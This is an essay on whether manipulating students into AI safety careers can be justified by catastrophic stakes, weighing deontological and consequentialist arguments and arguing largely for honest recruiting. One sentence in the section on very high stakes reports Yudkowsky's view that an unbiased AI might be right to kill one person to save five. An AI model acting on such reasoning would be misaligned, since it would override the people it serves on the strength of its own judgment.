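The most serious reply to the objection is that a big enough disaster overrides any moral rule. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore explain the main version, threshold deontology, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good. Threshold deontologists, unlike absolutists, make an exception when the consequences of obeying a rule become dire enough. They might say that you may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand.

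The threshold at which stakes justify a wrong can be fixed, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold is more plausible, and it helps the recruiter, because leaving two objections off a reading list is far less serious than torture and should take far less to justify. Many people would tell a lie to save one life, and only a strict absolutist would refuse to mislead a student about AI if eight billion lives really depended on it.

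Alexander and Moore also describe difficulties with the view, some of which Alexander has raised himself. Nobody has a good explanation of why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold is passed. If only consequences count from then on, a recruiter who thinks AI threatens everyone has already passed it, and no constraint on how she treats recruits would apply until the danger ends. Threshold deontologists can avoid this by assessing each act separately, as most accounts of emergencies do.

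The most famous account of this kind is Michael Walzer's in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He argued, hesitantly, that Britain could deliberately kill civilians by bombing German cities when a Nazi victory seemed close. He called this situation a supreme emergency. The danger had to be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and he thought the excuse had lapsed long before the bombing reached its height. Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* and stresses that the exemption is narrow, since the attacks must be necessary to avoid defeat. Brian Orend, another writer on just war, adds that such measures should be a last resort with a reasonable chance of success, and that the state should declare them publicly.

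Together, these writers require an extreme and imminent disaster, a real need to break the rule, a reasonable chance that breaking it will work, and no milder way to get the same result. Walzer had in mind a state under attack, but a plague could destroy a country as surely as an army could, so it matters little that AI is not an invader. Human extinction is clearly extreme enough. The other conditions are harder for a recruiter to meet.

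It is doubtful that the danger is imminent. Experts disagree about whether it is close, and even ten years is a long time compared with what Britain had in 1940. A recruiter could answer that the time left to act matters more than the time left before the disaster. If a researcher needs three years of training and the crucial decisions are four years away, recruiting has to happen soon. This is a good answer, but it still gives the recruiter months to fill a training programme, which is enough time for a student to spend an afternoon reading several objections.

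The claim that manipulation is necessary is even harder to defend. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) reports that some deontologists let constraints give way, especially when this is "the only way to avoid catastrophe". No recruiter could say this about manipulating one student, because there are other students and other ways of reaching this one. A few people may have skills so rare that nobody could replace them, but they are probably also the people best able to notice that the recruiter has left out an objection.

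Manipulating a recruit has a low chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that it gains a recruit could be much higher, but nobody has measured how much manipulation adds to what good information achieves. Milder means nearly always exist, such as stipends, mentors, honest talks and a second conversation a week later. To justify manipulation, a recruiter would have to try these first and find that they fall short. Being slower or more expensive doesn't count as falling short unless the delay or the cost would itself do serious harm.

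Even a recruiter who met every condition would still bear some moral responsibility for the manipulation. Walzer thought that people who rightly break a fundamental rule in an emergency still carry guilt for it. Many philosophers would agree that someone who breaks an outweighed duty still owes something, such as an apology or amends. On this view, a recruiter who misled a student for the sake of humanity would at least owe her the truth later. Many manipulative recruiters would presumably not want to tell her, since she might leave.

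### One recruit and the whole catastrophe

The catastrophe passes any sensible threshold, but the recruiter isn't choosing between manipulating one student and letting everyone die. In the invented example used earlier, pressure raises a student's chance of becoming a researcher by 2 percentage points, and each researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The organisers would therefore be certain to manipulate her, for a one in 50 million chance of preventing extinction.

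A defender of the recruiter can answer that expected harm should count. On these figures the manipulation saves 160 lives in expectation, which is not trivial. Small chances of huge disasters matter in other cases too. If a laboratory skipped a safety check and this created a one in 50 million chance of human extinction, its staff would have done something seriously wrong, even though skipping the check would probably harm no one.

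This answer is largely right, and anyone who ignores small chances altogether will have trouble explaining what the laboratory did wrong. But the laboratory's staff endanger other people without their agreement. The recruiter wants to wrong one person to make others slightly safer, and we are usually much less willing to let a small risk justify that. For example, a driver should probably take care to spare strangers a tiny risk, but may not lock a neighbour in his house for the day because the neighbour might drive badly.

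*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that our effects on the far future matter most in many important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. By the same figures, driving ten miles carries a one-in-50-million risk, and people wear seat belts for that too. They admit that things are less clear for individuals, whose actions may shift the risk of extinction by as little as one in ten billion, but they lean towards thinking that our intuitions about very small chances are unreliable. If they are right, the smallness of a one-in-50-million chance is only a weak reason not to manipulate the recruit. The objection has to rest instead on the fact that manipulation wrongs somebody else, while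 wearing a seat belt only takes the driver a second.

Organisers might prefer to defend a whole programme. If they manipulate 5,000 students, the same assumptions give them 100 extra researchers and lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. That seems much more likely to pass a threshold. But if the threshold is fixed, organisers whose plan fell slightly short could, perversely, make it permissible by planning to manipulate more students. Alexander noticed a similar oddity in threshold views generally. If you are one life short of the number that would permit killing an innocent person, you could pull one more person into danger and then kill the innocent person to save everyone in danger.

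The obvious remedy is to count the wrongs as well as the benefits. A programme that saves 800,000 lives in expectation by wronging 5,000 people has the same ratio as an organiser who saves 160 by wronging one, so the organisers gain nothing by counting the acts together. They could reply, as some deontologists do, that wrongs to different people don't add up because no single person suffers the total. But Alexander and Moore point out that, by the same reasoning, harms to different people don't add up either, so five deaths are no worse than one. Organisers who took this view could no longer appeal to the combined weight of eight billion deaths, on which their whole defence depends.

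The recruiter can therefore still appeal to expected harm, but has to make the case for each student separately. The relevant figure is how many more lives manipulation would save in expectation than the best honest attempt to interest the same student, not the full 160. If good mentoring would have raised her chance by 1.9 points, manipulation adds a tenth of a point, or 8 lives in expectation. Some consequentialists would still consider that enough, but a threshold deontologist has a good reason to reject the manipulation, because nearly all of the benefit was available without wronging anybody.

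### What Greaves and MacAskill's argument covers

People sometimes take strong longtermism to mean that anything goes if the future is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's text doesn't support this. After arguing about which options have the best effects, they ask what we ought to do, and they want an answer that people who reject consequentialism can accept. They call it the stakes-sensitivity argument:

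1. Suppose that a great deal of good depends on a choice, that no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and that only fairly minor personal prerogatives are affected. Then one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

A personal prerogative is a permission to favour your own life over the general good, for instance by living near your family. The first premise applies only where there are no serious side-constraints. In the second, Greaves and MacAskill have in mind decisions about where to give money or what career to choose, which they say don't require anyone to violate a side-constraint. Even if their argument implies that a student should choose AI safety, it doesn't imply that a recruiter may manipulate the student into it.

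They also consider whether their view would excuse atrocities such as the guillotine, and argue that it would not, for two reasons. A near-absolute ban is much more plausible for such serious wrongs, and there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. The first reason may not apply to manipulating a student, which is a far less serious wrong. The second does apply, because the field can recruit people without misleading them, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

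Greaves and MacAskill don't say exactly which constraints are serious, and in defending the first premise they take it as given that comparatively minor ones give way when a huge amount is at stake. They think it counts against Kant that he would not allow a lie to save a friend's life. A recruiter could therefore argue that leaving out a few objections violates only a minor constraint. Mogensen reports in *Staking Our Future* that an earlier version of the argument was broader, holding that non-consequentialist constraints in general tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. That wording comes much closer to permitting manipulation, but the 2021 version drops it.

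*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the 2021 principle "extremely modest" and notes that moderate deontologists allow even the most serious constraints to be overridden in some cases. That is correct, but a recruiter who uses this argument is relying on threshold deontology and has to meet its conditions. She can't cite Greaves and MacAskill for the conclusion that the stakes justify manipulation, because they never argued for it.

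She might instead say that the student ought to work on AI safety anyway, so a little guilt only helps her do her duty. Noggle suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. But hardly anyone thinks becoming an architect is seriously immoral. Even if the student did have a duty to join, Renzo counts it as manipulation if you get someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. A Briton in 1940 may have had a duty to enlist, but it would still have been wrong for his cousin to forge a letter from a dying friend to make him go.

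### Youth, dependence and later gratitude

Many recruits are undergraduates, and some depend on the people who recruit them. Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Customers expect a salesman to praise the car he is selling, but students place more trust in a mentor or teacher, and a mentor who hides the best objections betrays that trust.

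Dependence also makes ordinary pressure harder to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count it as manipulation when a patient takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward, and the doctor has authority over the patient's care. A student whose organiser helps to decide who gets next summer's fellowship is in much the same position. Even if the organiser never mentions the fellowship, the student will think of it. One remedy is to have someone else award the fellowship.

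Youth matters less directly. An undergraduate is an adult, and many of those whom AI safety groups attract are clever enough to refute a bad argument. They are still probably more vulnerable in other ways, because they may have few friends at a new university, little money and no previous career to compare with the one on offer. Manipulation that exploits these weaknesses is worse than the same tactics used on a 45-year-old engineer. School pupils deserve more protection still. But critics should not be too quick to suspect manipulation when a student makes a choice they think foolish. The writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists of making this mistake about poorer people. A student who drops out to work on AI risk may have thought about it harder than the people who worry about her.

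Suppose that ten years later the recruit likes the work, is good at it and is glad that somebody pushed her. Noggle gives a similar example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her. The recruit's gratitude is some evidence that the manipulation did her no lasting harm, and it may mean that she forgives the recruiter. But it doesn't show that the recruiter did her no wrong, since few philosophers think that harm to the target is the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

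The recruit's gratitude may also be unreliable. Ten years among people who work on AI risk will have shaped the values by which she now judges the retreat, and recruits who left angry are less likely to be around to give their opinion. The recruiter also couldn't know in advance which students would end up grateful, so she acted without anyone's consent.

The recruit's gratitude would count for more if she knew what the organisers had kept from her. Suppose they tell her they left out two strong objections on purpose, and she reads the objections and still thinks she made the right choice. She may then sincerely waive her complaint. But if the objections don't change her mind now, they might not have changed it then, and the organisers could have shown them to her at the start.

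## The consequentialist argument for honest recruiting

An organiser who cares only about results may not be moved by the complaint that she wronged a recruit. She still needs to know whether hiding the objections gets good results, and many consequentialists think it usually doesn't. They think a recruiter who counts all the effects, including those on her own judgement and on other people's trust, will find that honesty does more good, so they don't need to appeal to side-constraints.

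*Naive consequentialism* is the usual name for the mistake of counting only the immediate effects of an act. *Naive Consequentialism as a Thought Terminating Cliche* (2025) illustrates it with a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save two others. The standard reply is that such a doctor would endanger trust in medicine and so do more harm than good. But to show that a manipulative recruiter has miscalculated, we need to know how manipulation would backfire, and calling her naive doesn't tell us that.

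### Judging in your own favour

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people may sincerely seek power for the good of their group and then use it for themselves, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. They don't notice the bias because taking power seems right to them. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He recommends the seemingly contradictory rule that, for the good of the group, people should not cheat to gain power even when cheating would be good for the group. He remains a consequentialist, and supports the rule because people who think they have found an exception are so often wrong.

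An organiser who recruits many new members may get more funding, more friends and a better job. So when she concludes that misleading a student would be best for the world, that conclusion also serves her own interests.

Even a modest bias can make the organiser wrong on most of the occasions when she feels sure that misleading a student is justified. Suppose, hypothetically, that misleading a student would do more good than harm on 10 occasions out of 100, and that she recognises all 10. If she also sees a justification on 20% of the other 90, she makes 18 mistakes. She is then right on only 10 of the 28 occasions when she feels sure, or 36%.

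The argument has gaps. Yudkowsky mentions "historical statistics" about how such reasoning turns out but gives none, and we may not be able to infer much about a 20-year-old who runs a reading group from an evolved taste for power. The argument also depends on which way people are biased. Yudkowsky notes that beings who overestimated the harm they did by helping themselves would need the opposite rule. Some recruiters are too timid. For example, some organisers reportedly thought AI was a really big problem but too weird to mention, so they introduced newcomers to global poverty and animal welfare first. These organisers needed to be bolder only about saying what they thought.

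### What the recruit would infer

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests a different reason for honesty in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but pretends that picking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he weighs what would have happened if the friend had known he would do so. Usually the friend would never have told him the secret.

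The pretence is odd, because the friend has already told him, but Christiano thinks it is close to the truth. People judge him by his past behaviour, his reputation, their experience of similar people and their attempts to read his character, all of which depend partly on what he is really like.

A student likewise decides whether to attend a retreat partly by guessing how the organisers behave. An organiser tempted to hide the best objections from promising people should consider how a student would respond if he knew beforehand that she did this. He might stay at home, or come and doubt much of what he heard.

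An organiser may reply that the recruit will probably never find out what was hidden from him. Christiano compares bad behaviour that the victim has a 50% chance of detecting with bad behaviour that the victim has a 5% chance of detecting. He expects the victim to react about ten times as strongly in the second case, partly because a rarer penalty has to be larger to deter anyone. The expected penalty is then the same in both cases, because the second is a tenth as likely and ten times as large. The factor of ten comes from reasoning and not from data, so it may be well off. But a stronger reaction does fit the case of a recruit who discovers, two years into the job, an objection that his organisers knew about and hid, because he will probably wonder what else they hid.

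Christiano only adds a downside of lying to the calculation, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it, whereas Bok asks whether reasonable people would accept the justification for a lie. Christiano says he will probably lie if declining to answer a question would reveal something he wants to keep private.

Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objects that the test gives too much weight to other people's expectations. Someone hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis would disappoint his Nazi neighbours if they knew, but their disappointment should count for almost nothing morally. Similarly, an organiser who imagines what her fellow organisers would think of her might decide to push students harder. The test gives sensible advice about recruiting only if she considers mainly what the recruits would think.

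Six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but he thought his earlier attempts to give other moral norms a consequentialist justification had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". Other consequentialist arguments for honesty may have the same problem, because consequentialists who grew up believing in honesty would like to find that it has good consequences. One test is whether each argument would convince someone who was happy to lie.

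### Rules chosen in advance

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed these problems at length. Hare, a twentieth-century British philosopher, distinguished two levels of moral thinking. We use critical thinking to work out which rules and habits would have the best results if people like us adopted them. Most of the time, we think at the intuitive level and follow those rules without recalculating. Hare held that only an "archangel", a hypothetical being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, could do without the intuitive level.

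Even an unbiased recruiter has a reason to follow rules. When she is talking to a hesitant student late on the second night of a retreat, she cannot work out how one misleading sentence will affect his career, the other students and the field. A week earlier, she could have thought calmly and chosen rules by their likely results. She might have decided to name the best critics whenever she made a case, and to accept no career commitments until everyone had been home for a week. If the rules turned out badly, she could change them before the next retreat.

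Hoffman adds that it is much easier to improve a habit than to get each act right. When he wants to achieve something by speaking, he tends to think of plans that involve telling people the reasons for it. He thinks that if he got used to treating people as objects with levers, he would become better at manipulating them but worse at conveying information and evaluating arguments. This is one person's account of his own mind, but if it holds for others, it is a concern for a field whose recruiters often also do research.

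A two-level recruiter can even value honesty for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell explains that the attitudes it would be best to have may differ from those that are fitting under a consequentialist theory. Even if only welfare matters in itself, people who love honesty may produce more welfare than people who keep checking whether honesty will do the most good.

The traditional objection is that following a rule is irrational when you know that breaking it would be better. Hare's view allows exceptions in principle, particularly in unusual cases or when two good rules conflict. But a recruiter who wants to mislead a hesitant student at a retreat can hardly call the situation unusual, since she will meet another such student next month.

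### The danger of maximising

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks the goal itself can cause trouble. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing. EA tries to maximise the good, but its members cannot define or measure it, and they disagree about what it is. Some think that the more people there are in the distant future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite.

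Karnofsky asks whether utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, recommends honesty even when honesty persuades fewer people to act. He finds the answer unclear at best. If 80% of utilitarians in EA thought it did and 20% thought it didn't, he believes the community would have noticeably low integrity, and that the dishonest minority might make honesty less effective for everyone else.

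A maximiser could reply that the dishonest minority are just maximising badly. Karnofsky agrees that low integrity would probably be bad for most goals of people in EA, but he doubts that anyone can make this case convincingly enough to stop people from behaving badly. Spreading the goal of maximising something can also be bad for that goal, which matters for recruiters because they spread it. A student who learns from an organiser that only impact counts may apply the lesson with less judgement than the organiser has.

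People usually cite FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor who had said he was making money in order to give it away. FTX collapsed ten weeks after Karnofsky's essay appeared, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The essay looks prescient, but Karnofsky also wrote in it that EA mostly avoided the dangers he described. He said afterwards that he would make that part less reassuring.

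We can learn little from FTX about how to treat recruits. Bankman-Fried defrauded customers and investors, which is very different from pressuring students, and many fraudsters have had no interest in moral philosophy. We can't know whether he would have behaved better without utilitarianism. The case also doesn't show that manipulated recruits turn out worse than others.

Before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried looked like one of the best recruits EA had ever had. Karnofsky came to see community building as less valuable, partly because one of its biggest apparent successes now seemed to have done harm. Others in EA drew different lessons. One community builder thought the case discredited hardcore maximising and risk-taking but was little evidence about community building. Another wanted community building to change, because funders had rewarded organisers for growth and given them little reason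 to build good norms. On any of these readings, recruiters cannot measure success only by the number of people they recruit, because one recruit may do more harm than many others do good.

### An alarm that always rings

Manipulation would also have a downside even for a perfectly wise maximiser. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become extremely dangerous within ten years. She then hears a warning from a speaker who gives one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't.

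In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the speaker would raise the alarm in 90 of those. He would also raise it in 90 of the 900 situations where the danger is not real. Half of his alarms would therefore be true, so the student should raise her estimate from 10% to 50%.

Another speaker also raises the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real, but he raises it 80% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 cases, he gives 90 true alarms and 720 false ones. Since only 90 of his 810 alarms are true, the student should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 11%. If he raised the alarm equally often either way, she would learn nothing from it. She would need 19 independent alarms from speakers like him to move her estimate as far as one alarm from the reliable speaker.

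An unreliable speaker can still do well if the student mistakes him for a reliable one. She will then put the probability of danger at 50% when she should put it at 11%, and he may gain a recruit. But he also makes honest speakers less credible. Suppose, borrowing Karnofsky's proportions, that 80% of speakers are reliable, 20% are not, and the student can't tell which is which. On average, speakers then raise the alarm 24% of the time when there is no danger, so even an honest speaker's alarm should raise her estimate to only 29%.

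This should especially worry a recruiter who believes the danger is real, because she needs people to believe warnings. The example assumes that audiences eventually learn how often speakers exaggerate. How much exaggeration has reduced trust is an empirical question, but the incentive to exaggerate is fairly clear, because a recruiter who does so gains the recruit and shares the loss of credibility with everyone else who warns about AI.

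### A dispute about lying for the greater good

Effective altruists argued about this in January 2017, when the blogger Sarah Constantin published *EA Has a Lying Problem*. She quoted several prominent people who she thought put growth ahead of honesty. Ben Todd, the head of 80,000 Hours, had suggested that critics show their posts to the organisations they were criticising before publishing them. His colleague Robert Wiblin had favoured interpreting a pledge to give away 10% of one's income loosely, partly because more people would then take part. Constantin also criticised Animal Charity Evaluators for its estimates of how well vegan leaflets worked. In one study, only one of the 486 students who saw a leaflet became vegetarian.

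Constantin's main objection to lying for a good cause was that the argument for it "would work just as well if EA did no good at all". A movement that accepted the argument would be like a speaker who raises the alarm whether or not there was any danger. She contrasted exploitative persuasion, which profits from people's weaknesses, with cooperative persuasion, which gives them information they can use. For example, a salon helps someone with curly hair by telling her that it specialises in cutting curls.

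Some readers defended the opposite view. Constantin (2017), in *Response to criticism*, quotes Holly Elmore, who asked people to suppose that persuading "easy marks" led to more life-saving donations than persuading fewer people respectfully. "How many lives is extra respect worth?" she asked. Another reader, in a comment under *EA has a lying problem*, thought that keeping the movement alive "might be worth some compromises". But Hoffman, in *Between honesty and perjury*, supported Constantin because nobody can get much done in the long run without reliable sources of information.

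Constantin then admitted that she had exaggerated for effect. None of the statements she quoted were lies, and she had put words in Todd's mouth. He had replied that the 80,000 Hours career guide says what the organisation thinks, even about AI risk, where being open could make it look bad. Constantin was a virtue ethicist, so her own objection to dishonesty did not depend on doing the most good. But she thought utilitarians should be honest too, since people gain from being known as trustworthy. She compared dishonest promotion to a financial bubble. If people exaggerate the merits of a cause to attract supporters, who then exaggerate them further, a popular bad idea can end up with most of the money.

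Constantin exaggerated in an essay criticising dishonesty, and in some ways it worked. Young (2022), in *EA has a lying problem*, recalls that the essay "consumed the EA discourse" and ranks it among the best three or so criticisms of EA he has read. Animal Charity Evaluators denied any intent to deceive, but it added a longer disclaimer to its leafleting report, took down a calculator that could mislead donors and updated its list of mistakes. These changes came from the part of the essay that people could check, while the exaggerated parts mostly produced arguments about Constantin. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, agreed with her main points but thought the essay lacked the cooperative spirit it was promoting. Another commenter called her methods contemptible, yet wanted to give candour almost absolute priority over immediate benefits, arguing that people undervalue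 integrity even when they try to correct for this. Still, a milder essay might have had far fewer readers.

The most troubling comment for honest recruiters came from someone who doubted that honesty leads to growth. The commenter guessed that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, could have been much sloppier and still directed about as much money to charities. It seemed to the commenter that people believe honesty wins in the long run partly because they want the world to be just. Carl Shulman replied that honesty and success are more closely linked if you measure total impact and not just growth. This is plausible for AI safety, where a thousand recruits who misunderstand the problem may be worth less than a hundred who understand it. But an honest organiser's group may shrink this term, while the benefits of her honesty come years later and go mostly to others.

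### Secret exceptions

Much of the case for honesty depends on people finding out, or at least guessing, how recruiters behave. This leaves room for exceptions. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that if only results matter, it can be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly. He added that this opinion should itself be kept "comparatively secret". In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and act on it. Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the way colonial officials governed people by principles they kept to themselves.

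Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They are right that consequentialism cannot rule out a lie that nobody will ever discover and that does more good than the truth. But they also accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances, as Brad Hooker, who disagrees with them, notes in *Publicity in morality*.

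Recruiting is an especially bad place for secret exceptions to honesty. A secret is safest when one person acts once and tells nobody, but recruiters work in teams, train their successors and write down what works. Worse, successful recruits join the organisation, so the organisers would have to keep the secret from their own new colleagues. Within two years, a recruit may be running the workshop herself, with access to the old planning notes.

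Defending secret exceptions in public also makes the defender harder to believe. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer recommends giving about 10% of income because the true demands of utilitarianism would put people off. Caplan says the paper on secrecy "strongly confirms my suspicions". He is guessing at Singer's motives, and Singer may sincerely think a modest target raises the most money. But readers who know that Singer accepts some useful deceptions will find it harder to rule out Caplan's explanation. A recruiter who defended secret exceptions would have the same problem whenever she told students how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

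### When the stakes get very high

If results justify the rule against manipulation, good enough results should justify breaking it. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle. He imagines someone refusing to push one person in front of a train to save five, on the grounds that humans can never be certain enough that it will work. He admits this answer seems like a dodge, and thinks a well-designed AI without human biases might be right to push. A consequentialist recruiter can therefore ask whether human extinction is serious enough to justify an exception for her too.

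The best reply is that self-serving mistakes do the most harm when the stakes are high. Take the organiser who is right on 10 of the 28 occasions when she feels sure that misleading a student is for the best. If she does 10 units of good each time she is right and 10 units of harm each time she is wrong, she does 100 units of good and 180 of harm, a net loss of 80. If everything is a thousand times as important, the net loss is 80,000. Higher stakes may also make her errors more frequent, since frightened people who think they are saving the world are probably less careful.

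But this reply works only if the harm of a mistake grows with the stakes. Suppose that a mistake does 10 units of harm however dangerous AI is, because it only wastes a year of a student's life. If each success is now worth 10,000 units, the same organiser does 100,000 units of good and still only 180 of harm, so a consequentialist would have to tell her to go ahead.

The dispute thus depends on how much harm mistakes do. They do much more harm than a wasted year if they make people ignore true warnings about AI, or if they bring in researchers whose false beliefs lead the field to back the wrong projects. Both harms grow with the danger, because a field that has to prevent a catastrophe needs credibility and good judgement more than one that doesn't. Even a recruiter with short timelines, who can disregard long-term damage, still has to consider damage during the next few years, when safety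 researchers may need governments and companies to believe them at short notice.

The consequentialist case for honesty is strong but conditional. It gives a recruiter good reason to distrust any calculation that favours deceiving a student, especially when a lot is at stake, but it cannot show that such a calculation is always wrong.

### Saying what you believe

An honest recruiter can instead say what she believes and why, then ask what is wrong with it. She might tell a student, "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades. Some people I respect think that is far too high, and this is the best article by one of them. Where do you think I've made a mistake?" Her estimate of 10% is informative because she would have said 1% if she believed that.

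An organiser doesn't have to explain everything at once. At a student fair, she may have time for only two sentences. "There's a decent chance AI could kill us all" and "we aren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough" are both honest openings for someone who believes them, though they will attract different people. The gentler claim becomes misleading if she uses it to hide the stronger one from a student who asks what she really thinks.

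An honest recruiter does not have to sound calm. If she is frightened, she can say so. If she thinks a talented engineer is wasting his time in advertising, she can tell him that and write to him again next month. She should also be ready to hear that she is wrong about AI, or about him. If she is unsure whether she is maximising the right thing, a newcomer's objections are an easy way to find out.

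Some students will hear both sides and choose another career. A few of them would have done valuable work on AI safety, and the recruiter has to accept that loss. Others will have found a real flaw in her argument, which she can correct before she speaks to the next student.

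## Whether pressure selects conformists and weakens a group's reasoning

Critics of high-intensity recruiting think the students who find flaws in a recruiter's argument are among the first to leave, and she can't correct a flaw if they leave before telling her about it. They also think pressure makes the students who stay reason worse. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often conflate them. A retreat might put off every sceptic without changing how anyone thinks, or it might attract a good mix of people and then teach them all to stop objecting. In the first case the group has to recruit differently, while in the second it may already have the critics it needs but not be hearing their objections.

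### Alice and Bob

Hawking explained the first claim in 2022 by imagining two undergraduates at the opening session of an introductory EA course. Alice has argued with communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. She is used to hearing arguments she can't answer on the spot from people who have had longer to prepare, and she doesn't take that as a reason to agree. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the organisers thank her, give no real answer and keep building on those assumptions. She is unimpressed. Bob came to university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him. If they are right, he can do important work alongside close friends who share his values. He doesn't know how he would tell if they were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right.

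Hawking calls this model speculative, though one of his friends had almost exactly Alice's experience. Even polite, sensible organisers will get more from an afternoon with Bob than from one with Alice if they expect praise for the number of committed members they have at the end of the year. This becomes a problem when many groups make the same choice every year, and when the Bobs become organisers and use the methods that worked on them. Hawking also points out that in a community that doubles every year, half the members have been there for less than a year. A fast recruiting method can change such a community before anyone notices, especially since people like Alice don't come back to explain why they left.

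Suppose 200 Alices and 800 Bobs come to introductory talks, and organisers can recruit them patiently or with pressure.

| Method | Alices who join | Bobs who join | Total | Alices' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recruiting | 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Pressure | 8 | 120 | 128 | 6% |

Pressure more than doubles the total, so an organiser who reports only the total will appear very successful. But she has lost 12 Alices while gaining 80 Bobs. Pressure is therefore the better choice unless one Alice is worth more than about 6.7 Bobs.

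Some people in the field believe in bigger differences than that. In the microdoom model where a tenth of the people do most of the good, someone at the 90th percentile is worth nearly nine people at the median. If every Alice were at the 90th percentile and every Bob at the median, patient recruiting would yield the equivalent of about 214 Bobs, and pressure 189. But if an Alice were worth only three Bobs, pressure would yield 144 and patient recruiting 100.

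Hawking thinks the very best AI safety researchers all have unusually good habits of forming and testing beliefs, so a field that gives up those habits to get more researchers risks trading its best people for its worst. He gives no data for this. It is also unclear how well readiness to object at a first meeting predicts good research. A student who objects to everything is no better at telling good arguments from bad ones than a student who accepts everything. Bob might be right to be impressed. To find out whether he is a conformist or just quick, someone would have to see whether he also accepts a bad argument.

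The break-even point also depends heavily on the recruitment rates. If pressure brought in 80 Bobs instead of 120, an Alice would need to be worth only a little more than 3.3 Bobs for patience to be the better method. If pressure put off 6 Alices instead of 12, she would need to be worth more than 13.3. Nobody has measured these rates, so an organiser can't use the model to choose a method, only to see that counting recruits is not enough.

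Alice may also improve other people's work. The 128 pressured recruits would make 16 discussion groups of eight. Even if the organisers spread their eight Alices as widely as possible, half of the groups would have none. The 60 patient recruits would fill only seven or eight groups, but each could have two or three Alices. A defender of pressure could fairly reply that about as many groups contain an Alice either way, and that pressure adds eight more groups. Whether the extra groups help depends on what their members do. People who never question an assumption can still write useful software under someone else's direction, but if they choose the field's research priorities, one bad assumption could waste years of other people's work.

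Hawking's own history fits his model. He had read about EA for years before university, but his local group immediately put him off because it seemed to be trying too hard. He later got to know some older members who never tried to convert him and whose reasoning he admired, and he eventually came to share their interests. He is fairly sure this would have happened much sooner if he had never met the student group. This is only one case, recalled by someone who already disliked the group's methods, but it suggests that some Alices who are put off still join later.

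### A conversion and its aftermath

The best-known account of the second claim comes from Dave Banerjee, the former president of Columbia's EA group, who wrote about his experience in 2023. Three months after he got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference and loved it. At the retreat he felt lost. People kept discussing strange ideas he knew nothing about, so he nodded and occasionally said they made sense. He knew that no single conversation should change his mind much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it.

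How much Banerjee should have changed his mind depends on why the people he met agreed. Suppose a student gives some claim a 10% chance of being true, and each person she meets would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If ten people had each studied the question alone and all endorsed the claim, she should raise her estimate to more than 85%. If all ten were repeating the same book, their agreement would count as a single endorsement, and she should raise it to only 14%. If the organisers had invited only people who endorsed the claim, their agreement would tell her nothing, and she should stay at 10%. A newcomer at a retreat can rarely tell which of these situations she is in. Banerjee's rule of changing his mind only a little after each conversation was sensible, but he could still have become too confident if he treated the conversations as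 independent.

Checking claims would have helped, but Banerjee thinks retreats leave no time for it. Participants at his five-day retreat could have gone to their rooms to look for counterarguments to a confident claim, but they would have missed the conversations they had come for. They were also in an unfamiliar place among people they wanted to impress, so disagreeing felt risky. Participants can read after they get home, but Banerjee thinks that by then they have to argue themselves out of a belief they already hold. This took him several months and some published criticisms of EA, including Hawking's.

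The social rewards for agreeing made the problem worse. Banerjee wants experienced members to ask newcomers why they take AI safety seriously, even at the risk of talking them out of it.

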